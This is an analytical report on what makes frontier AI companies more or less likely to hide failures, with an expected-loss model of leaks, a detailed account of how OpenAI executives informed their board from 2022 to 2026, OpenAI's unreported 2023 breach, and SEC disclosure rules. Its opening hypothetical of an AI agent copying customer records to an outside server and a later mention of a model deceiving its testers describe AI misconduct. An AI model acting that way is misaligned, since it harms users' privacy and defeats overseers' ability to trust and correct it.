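# What makes frontier AI companies more or less likely to conceal failures

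## What concealment means and why a company might choose it

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions for hundreds of millions of people and, as agents, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. These companies test their models before release, run them on their own machines and keep the logs of what users and models said and did. The company is therefore usually the first to know when something goes wrong, and sometimes nobody else can find out. Whether anyone else hears of it depends partly on the law and the character of the people in charge. It also depends on who owns the company, how many employees know, what they stand to lose by talking, and whether anyone outside has independent evidence.

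In this report, a failure is a model behaving harmfully or out of control, a security breach, or a company breaking its own safety procedure. Concealment means knowing of a failure and deliberately keeping it from people with a claim to know, such as the board, regulators, victims or the public. Withholding information from people without such a claim is not concealment. For example, a company may find a security flaw in its software, warn the customers at risk, and keep the technical details from the public until it has fixed the flaw.

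Delay, minimization and non-discovery look like concealment from outside. Suppose a company's AI agent copies a file of customer records to an outside server during a routine coding task. The company conceals the failure if its head of security discovers the transfer and its chief executive orders that neither the board nor the customers be told. It delays disclosure if it could tell customers in March but waits until June because it wants to launch a new model in April. It minimizes the failure if it notifies customers promptly but mentions only "a small number of test files", making the failure look smaller than it knows it to be. The case is non-discovery if the company stays silent only because nobody has read the log that recorded the transfer.

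Concealment can be hard to separate from delay and non-discovery. A deliberate delay has the same effect as concealment while it lasts, and the customers in the example went three months without watching for fraud. A company can also be to blame for not discovering a failure if it preferred not to look. But that needs a different remedy, because penalizing companies for staying silent about known failures doesn't make them check their logs for unknown ones.

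### The companies

Five companies are central to this subject. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its owners' returns) controlled by a nonprofit, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The nonprofit owns about 26% and Microsoft about 27% (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026, but a company of its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also publicly traded,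 and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

That leaves OpenAI as the only one of the five without publicly traded shares, either its own or a parent company's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). The difference matters because securities law requires listed companies to tell investors certain things that a private company can keep to itself.

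### When hiding pays

A company that discloses a failure loses money through lawsuits, lost customers, a postponed launch or regulatory scrutiny. Call that loss D. If it hides the failure and is later exposed, it normally loses more, because it faces consequences for both the failure and the concealment. Call that loss E. If the probability of exposure is p, a company that hides a failure can expect to lose p × E. Hiding therefore has the lower expected loss when p × E is less than D, or equivalently when p is less than D/E. This model covers only the financial incentive. It leaves out conscience and legal duty, and many executives would disclose even at a loss.

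What determines p? Suppose that n insiders know of the failure and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability q of leaking it within the period that matters. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − q, and all of them do with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

As an illustration, let D be 10, E be 40 and q be 2%. Hiding the failure then has a lower expected loss than disclosing it only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. With 12 insiders, p is about 21.5% and the expected loss from hiding is 8.6, slightly less than the 10 from disclosing. With 15 insiders, p is about 26% and the expected loss rises to about 10.5, so disclosing is better. With 100 insiders, p is about 87% and the expected loss is about 35, even though each insider is as discreet as before.

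Features of a company matter because they move one of these quantities. The table changes one thing at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Illustrative change | Hiding pays while p is below | Largest number of insiders at which hiding still pays |
|---|---|---|
| None (D = 10, E = 40, q = 2%) | 25% | 14 |
| A launch race doubles D to 20 | 50% | 34 |
| A fine for hiding raises E to 100 | 10% | 5 |
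| Pressure on staff cuts q to 0.5% | 25% | 57 |
| Outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out unaided | 25% | 9 |

A race to launch raises D but has little effect on E, because the model is already on the market by the time anyone exposes the failure. A tender offer, an organised sale in which employees of a private company may sell some of their shares to investors, has the same effect. Bad news lowers the sellers' proceeds if it comes out the week before the sale, but not if it comes out a year later. Laws that require little reporting keep E low. Vested equity, the shares or share-like units an employee has already earned, can lower q if the employee fears losing it or seeing it fall in value. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, can also lower q.

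The number of insiders, n, is what a company controls most directly. It can tell fewer people, but people who don't know of a failure can't help repair it. Outside evaluators such as METR, which test a company's models or examine its incidents, increase n if the company lets them see the evidence. Users may also discover a failure themselves. If r is the chance that outsiders discover it without any leak, p becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)^n, the formula used for the table's last row. When only the company controls the usage logs, r stays small for any failure that users can't see on their own screens.

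When p is close to 1, disclosure is the obvious choice. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible share listing in June 2026 and announced it immediately. O'Brien quotes the company as explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it". A share filing is not a failure, but the same reasoning applies to failures.

Real figures for D and E are scarce, and the nearest come from cyberattacks on publicly traded companies. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of their research, separates attacks that companies disclosed at once from attacks that companies kept quiet and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a disclosure and by 3.56% in the month after a discovery. Used as D and E, these figures put the threshold at about 20%. The true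 threshold was probably higher, and hiding more tempting, because the hidden attacks were more severe and the companies that hid them would probably have lost more than 0.72% by disclosing them. The researchers also found that the silent companies had fewer analysts following them and a lower risk of litigation. This is what we would expect from the model, since fewer watchers mean a lower p and fewer lawsuits mean a lower E.

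### How well insiders keep secrets

The result of the worked example depends almost entirely on q, and 2% was a guess. The best-known attempt to measure such a rate is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He wanted to know whether vast alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. His model makes the same core assumptions as the one above. Each conspirator has a small, independent chance of leaking each year, a single leak exposes the secret, and exposure by outsiders does not count.

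Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that did come out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, Grimes assumed that by the time of exposure the odds of it had reached at least one half, and then solved for the rate per person. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives about 245 per million. At the lowest rate, a secret that some 2,500 people share has only a 5% chance of coming out within five years. (Grimes later repaired the equations for groups whose size changes over time; Grimes's *Correction* (2016) leaves the results for groups of constant size as they were.)

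These rates are far below 2%. At the highest of them, with D at 10 and E at 40, a company would be better off hiding a failure for a year even if more than 1,100 insiders knew about it. If that were the true rate in AI companies, the number of employees who knew about a failure would hardly deter a company from hiding it.

There are good reasons to doubt this estimate. In the most detailed criticism, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that the size of an institution is not the number of people who know its secret. The 30,000 in the PRISM estimate is the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes used the large figure to be generous to the conspirators, which is reasonable for a lower bound but makes the result nearly useless for estimating how likely an informed employee is to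 leak.

Hagen's other objections point the opposite way. The three exposed secrets are a biased sample because secrets that stayed hidden could not be included, so insiders look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes concedes this is possible but thinks the generous assumptions outweigh it. A single leak is also not always enough. Several people, including Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, had disclosed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did so with documents in 2013, but little came of their disclosures. So q in the formula has to mean the chance that an insider leaks and that others believe the leak. If only one leak in four convinces anybody, a q of 2% falls to 0.5%, the same drop as from pressure on staff in the table. This is a serious matter in an AI company, where the proof is often in logs that an employee cannot lawfully take.

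Still, Hagen accepts that, other things being equal, a secret is more likely to come out when more people know it. That part of the model seems reliable, but its exact percentages are not, and the model fails in three other ways.

Leaks are not independent. Colleagues talk to each other, share a lawyer's advice and watch what happens to the first person who complains. If all hundred insiders in the example take their cue from one respected engineer, so that either everyone talks or nobody does, p is 2% and not 87%. Real offices fall somewhere in between, which means that a large n protects the public less than the formula suggests. (A group that does talk is easier to believe than a lone voice, and this wins some of the protection back.)

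Executives also discount the future. An executive who counts a loss three years away at half its size compares 10 with 20 instead of 40, and will hide the failure at any p below 50%. One who expects to have left by then may count the loss at even less. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret just long enough to serve their purpose. For a company, that purpose may be a launch or a share sale a few weeks away.

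The third problem is that the model applies only once the company knows about a failure. Many failures go unnoticed, so there is no decision to analyse. Heavier penalties for concealment could, at the margin, discourage companies from looking for failures, since a company that never looks never has to choose between D and the risk of E. Companies do have other reasons to look, chiefly that they can't fix failures they haven't found.

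### The cases nobody can study

The bias in Grimes's sample affects the whole subject. Successful concealment leaves no case to examine, so everything known about concealment comes from attempts that failed, either immediately or eventually.

This distorts the mix of known cases as well as the total. Imagine 100 concealed failures, 80 of them known to 5 insiders each and 20 known to 100 insiders each, with q at 2% as before. About 8 of the small secrets and 17 of the large ones would come out. Anyone studying those 25 cases would find that roughly two thirds involved a hundred people and might conclude that concealment usually involves large groups, when four fifths of the concealed failures were known to only five people. Similarly, a collection of known cases will overrepresent failures that employees talked about and underrepresent those that silence clauses kept hidden. A lack of known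 cases at one company is equally hard to interpret, because the company may have had few failures, disclosed them all, missed them, or hidden them well.

Research on cyberattacks gives a rough idea of how many failures may be missing from the public record. Publicly traded companies disclosed about 300 attacks between 2010 and 2015, while a Verizon report cited by CLS Blue Sky Blog counted more than 20,000 data breaches in the US private sector over the same period. The comparison is loose, because most American businesses are not publicly traded and many breaches are trivial. Evidence that surfaces whether or not anyone wants to leak it, such as documents a court orders a company to hand over in an unrelated dispute, is less prone to selection bias and deserves extra weight.

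Known cases can show how information about a failure spreads from the people who have it to the people who don't. Cases are easier to compare if the same questions are asked of each. The first is who knew about the failure. The answer gives a rough count of those people and separates concealment from cases where the company never discovered the failure. It also shows whether the board, a regulator or the victims knew, since a company may tell one of these and not another. The second question is who revealed the failure, which could be the company, an employee, an evaluator, a user, an attacker or a court. The third is how long the disclosure lag was, meaning the time between the company learning of the failure and the public learning of it. Outsiders usually depend on the company for the starting date, so they can often establish only a minimum lag.

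No document settles which feature of a company led it to disclose or conceal a failure, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. An employee's leak, for example, matters much more if the company had decided to say nothing than if it was going to announce the failure the next morning.

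## What OpenAI's executives told their board, 2022 to 2026

A board has a strong claim to know about its company's failures, because it can replace the executives responsible. But directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. An executive may be able to hide something from them just by leaving it out of a briefing. The best-documented example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, citing a lack of candour, and took him back five days later. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, and several of the people involved testified under oath in the case.

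### Who could stop a release, and who informed them

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019. Three bodies have had the power to stop it from releasing a model.

| Body | Members | What it could block | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board, as of November 2023 | Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | In principle anything, since it could dismiss the chief executive | Altman and the other executives |
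| Deployment Safety Board | Representatives of OpenAI and Microsoft | The release of a powerful new model by either company | The teams that wanted to release the model |
| Safety and Security Committee, from September 2024 | Four directors from outside the management: Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | The release of a model with unresolved safety problems | Briefings from OpenAI's management |

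The nonprofit board had the broadest power, but firing the chief executive is a clumsy response to a missed safety review. Its outside members also had few sources of information of their own. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

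The Deployment Safety Board could review only what somebody submitted to it. Toner said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge.

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. Management still briefs the committee, but employees can also write to it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warned the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If the researchers are right, the committee now depends more on what management chooses to tell it.

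### Four episodes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis's testimony should be treated with caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such ties to him.

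Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the 2023 crisis, answered in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project and that its underlying model had been available for more than eight months. This was a reasonable view of the launch before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would become. The episode still shows that OpenAI's executives could make an important decision without the board hearing of it, though there was no failure to conceal.

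In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some Bing search users in India. The test was a failure of safety procedure, because the Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

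OpenAI's outside directors found out about the test much sooner, but by chance. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test in the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

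Microsoft's admission makes this the best supported of the safety complaints, but it does not show what Altman knew during those six hours. If he knew that Microsoft had skipped the review and chose not to mention it, he concealed a failure from his board. If he did not know, OpenAI's problem was instead that an employee in the hallway knew about the skipped review and the chief executive did not.

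According to Hagey, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one of them.

The other complaint is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If Murati is right, the statement was false, but Altman may still have believed it, perhaps because he misunderstood the lawyers or heard what he wanted to hear.

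OpenAI has answered these complaints about safety procedure in general terms. When Toner repeated them on a podcast in May 2024, Taylor replied that an outside review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety concerns. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

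The last episode involves OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. For several years Altman, not OpenAI, legally controlled the fund. Toner said in 2024 that Altman never told the board this while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. A regulatory filing records that he gave up control in March 2024, so his earlier control is not in doubt.

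Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. According to Lopatto, Altman said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. He also confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. Even if Altman gained nothing from the fund, the directors needed to know who controlled it to judge whether he had a conflict of interest.

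### The dismissal and the WilmerHale review

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In 2023 the three outside directors asked him for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away, so the directors judged Altman's candour without hearing his side.

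On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. In an internal memo soon afterwards, OpenAI ruled out malfeasance as the reason. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes both the memo and Shear.

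More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever came to support Altman's return and testified that he did so to save the company from destruction, Fortune (2026) reported.

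Taylor and Summers then formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman and Brockman. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board's decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

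OpenAI did not publish the interviews, the documents or any findings on individual episodes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers thought Altman had told the directors the truth about safety approvals. The published findings mostly concern the old board's reasons for acting. A board can dismiss someone for reasons unrelated to safety even if it was also given false information about safety.

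WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever for the review. He said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but was too far removed from the process to judge how good the investigation was.

### What Musk's lawsuit added

The lawsuit produced a good deal of testimony, some documents and almost no findings.

The testimony is largely unfavourable to Altman. Sutskever told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Murati said Altman was deceptive at times and accused him of saying opposite things to different people. Former directors, including Toner, attributed his dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

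Several of these witnesses had reasons to slant their evidence. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever repeated the accusation even though he also had reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

The documents include the memo, with its screenshots, and text messages from the days after the dismissal. They establish that the complaints about Altman's honesty existed in 2023, before Musk sued, but they are weaker evidence that the complaints were true. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo has a section on what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever never asked Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board.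 His account of this episode is therefore not independent of Murati's. Looking back, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The court did not decide whether Altman misled his directors. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) explains that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's promises to him, and might not have settled the question about Altman and his directors.

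### Hidden failures or a fight over trust

The board may have missed failures because it depended on executives for information. The India test fits this explanation well. So does the false claim about the three additions to GPT-4, if Hagey's account is right, since Toner discovered the truth only because she asked for proof. In both cases, the directors could not have learned of the problem from what Altman told them.

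A rival reading, also well supported, is that the dispute was about trust and power and that no serious safety failure lay behind it. WilmerHale and Shear both denied that safety was the reason for Altman's removal. Much of Sutskever's memo is about management, such as Altman's alleged practice of setting executives against one another. Sutskever waited for a favourable majority, as people do in a power struggle, although anyone who wanted the vote to succeed would have done the same. Murati, the source of most of the evidence, wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

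The second reading seems right about how serious the known episodes were. No evidence has emerged that the India test hurt anyone, and none of the other episodes involves a model causing harm. But this doesn't show that the board was well enough informed. Directors who learn of a skipped review from a chance conversation would probably learn of a more dangerous one in the same way, or not at all. The lack of a known serious failure is also weak evidence that none occurred, because the people best placed to know of one were the executives whose candour was in dispute.

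### Employees as a check

Some employees helped the board before it dismissed Altman. One told a director what had happened in India, Murati supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever compiled them. After the dismissal, about nine in ten employees threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the offer in doubt. Employees planning to sell shares therefore had a reason to want him back, whether or not he had been honest with the board.

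It is hard to say how much this mattered, because employees also feared for their jobs and their work, and the board had given them no evidence to weigh against those fears. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thinks the records Murati produced mostly confuse her own story. But she could have wanted Altman corrected without wanting the company to collapse.

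Holding equity doesn't stop everyone from speaking out, either. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

The crisis suggests that employees are more useful to a board as sources than as allies. A single employee can tell a director about a skipped review without much risk of harming colleagues. If the board then dismisses the chief executive, all of them may suffer, and directors who expect a revolt will be slower to act on what they hear. The dismissal might have gone better if the directors had explained their reasons. Sutskever himself thought the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

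### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors, also depends on others for its information. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, if management concluded that a model did not need stronger safeguards, or that its existing safeguards were sufficient, management also had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the trust before going ahead.

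These rules give the trustees a right to documents that OpenAI's directors sometimes had to ask for, but management writes the reports. Under the same policy, employees could report violations anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, an Anthropic employee. The trustees can elect directors who ask hard questions, but those directors would still need a reason to ask, as Toner did when she asked for proof of the three approvals.

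## OpenAI's unreported 2023 breach and the duties of listed companies

OpenAI's executives did tell their board about one failure that they kept from the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into the online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The executives also told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency. The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024 from a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

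Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that OpenAI's executives did not report the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought that national security was not at risk, since as far as they could tell the hacker was a private person who was not working for another country. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

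The first reason is a good one for not warning customers. The second is weaker, because OpenAI judged the hacker's likely background by itself. It did not call the FBI, so nobody with better means of tracing hackers checked its conclusion.

Whether OpenAI concealed the breach depends on who should have been told about it. The board and the employees knew, and no customers were among the victims. That leaves the government, which OpenAI had no general legal duty to inform, and investors. TechCrunch reported in late April 2023 that venture capital funds had bought more than $300 million of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the funds about the breach. If nobody did, they have the strongest case that it was concealed from them.

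The disclosure lag was at least 14 months, which is surprisingly long for a secret that executives had told the whole company. If about 400 people heard the announcement and the chance of exposure within 15 months was one half, each person's chance of leaking over that period was about 0.17%, less than a tenth of the 2% in the earlier worked example. A single case can't establish a rate, and many employees may have thought the breach too minor to leak.

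### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. He sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. He said he had shown the memo to colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to board members after a major security incident, and that OpenAI gave him an official warning for going to the board. When the company dismissed him in 2024, its stated reason was that he had leaked a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed sensitive material and that asking outsiders for comments in this way was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company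 told him that the memo was why he was dismissed and not merely warned.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims. She added that the company had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

The two accounts agree that he shared a document outside the company but disagree about why OpenAI fired him. They could both be partly right, since an employer may punish a minor offence more harshly when it already resents the employee. The dismissal came months after the memo, which makes the memo somewhat less likely to be the main cause. The warning, if he described it correctly, matters more here than the dismissal. OpenAI's directors relied on employees to tell them what executives left out, and a warning for writing to the board would discourage employees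 from doing so.

The dates don't fit together well either. Aschenbrenner spoke of an incident that happened after he wrote his memo, while Bourgeois said the breach happened before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Either one of them is mistaken or Aschenbrenner was talking about a different incident, which OpenAI has not described publicly.

### What a listed company has to tell investors

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. The main ones are an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and a short report (Form 8-K) after certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive. The annual report lists risk factors, which are things that could make the shares a bad investment, and the quarterly reports update that list.

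Most of these duties depend on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it. The definition comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in TSC Industries v. Northway, which *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) still cites. For an event that may not happen, the court said in 1988 that materiality depends on both its probability and its size. A small chance of a ruinous loss can therefore be material.

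A listed company does not have to publish every material fact, however. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, over half-truths (statements that mislead because of what they leave out) but not over pure silence. The SEC can still penalize a company for staying silent if a specific rule required disclosure.

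Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company, but it can omit technical details that would help an attacker. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

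The four days start when the company decides that the breach is material, not when it discovers the breach. The rule requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", and the legal technology company Vaquill warns boards against waiting for an exact dollar figure. But the people who would be embarrassed by the report still decide when the four days start.

A company can also report an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general category with no deadline. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to Form 8-K, Upbound Group did this in 2026 for incidents that it called immaterial based on what it knew at the time. ComplianceHub counted 80 Form 8-K filings about cyber incidents by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, and only 26 of the filings used Item 1.05. Companies evidently report many incidents that they don't consider material, perhaps because they expect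 the news to come out anyway.

The rule's future is uncertain. Two SEC commissioners opposed it from the start, and LexBlog describes continuing efforts to rescind it since Paul Atkins became chair in April 2025. That November the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company it had accused of misleading investors about its security. Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026) reports that five financial trade associations asked the SEC on 10 April 2026 to repeal Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably. The letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), asks for the same changes for foreign companies with US listings.

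The SEC has since made several proposals to reduce reporting, including one in autumn 2026 to limit what companies disclose about executive pay (Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). Another idea, according to Thomson Reuters, would let companies omit any immaterial item. This would barely affect Item 1.05, which already covers only material incidents. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in late June 2026, when River Financial Corp reported an incident and then amended its report three times. Repealing Item 1.05 would require a formal proposal, a comment period and a final vote. Lawyers expected the SEC under Atkins to keep watching cybersecurity disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026).

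### Applying the rule to OpenAI's breach

Item 1.05 did not apply to OpenAI in April 2023, because the company was private and the rule did not yet exist. But suppose OpenAI had been listed and the rule had been in force.

The breach would have counted as a cybersecurity incident. The SEC's definition covers unauthorized events on a company's information systems that put the confidentiality of its information at risk, and an outsider reading the staff forum easily meets it.

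OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the breach was material. The executives' reasons for staying silent only partly address this question. The hacker stole no customer data, which reduces the likely cost, but whether the hacker worked for a foreign government matters to investors only if it changes how the theft affects the company. Investors would mainly need to know how much the stolen design details were worth to a competitor.

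As an invented example, if OpenAI were valued at $28 billion and there were a 5% chance that a rival would use the stolen details to wipe out a tenth of that value, the expected loss would be 5% of $2.8 billion. That is $140 million, or 0.5% of the company's value, which many lawyers would call immaterial. If the chance were 40%, the expected loss would be 4% of the company's value, and silence would be hard to defend. The SEC also expects companies to consider harm that is hard to price, such as damage to their reputation or competitive position. OpenAI's value depended largely on technical knowledge that its rivals lacked, so a theft of design details was more serious for OpenAI than it would be for a supermarket chain.

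If OpenAI had decided on Monday 10 April 2023 that the breach was material, its report would have been due on Friday 14 April. Investors and the public would have read about the breach more than a year before the Times reported it.

If OpenAI had been listed and had judged the breach immaterial, it would not have had to file a Form 8-K. It would still have had to word its next quarterly report carefully, because a warning that hackers "could" steal its secrets might have misled investors when a hacker had already done so.

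From what is publicly known, the second outcome seems more likely. The hacker did not reach the models, the business kept running, and executives who wanted to keep quiet could have made a respectable case for it. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to decide whether to disclose the breach and defend that decision, but it probably would not have had to announce the breach.

Other kinds of failure fit the rule even less well. The test of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft skipped a safety review, involved no intruder. A model deceiving its testers isn't a cybersecurity incident unless the model also gets into systems or data it has no permission to use. Investors learn of such failures through the general rules on risk factors and half-truths, if at all.

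### What binds a private company

Private companies don't have to file periodic reports or Form 8-K, but they are still subject to anti-fraud law, because Rule 10b-5 applies to any sale of securities. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million, with fraud. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. As with listed companies, however, a fraud claim is harder to bring over silence than over a false statement. A venture fund that bought OpenAI shares in April 2023 would have a much better case if someone had assured it that the company had suffered no security breaches than if nobody had mentioned the subject.

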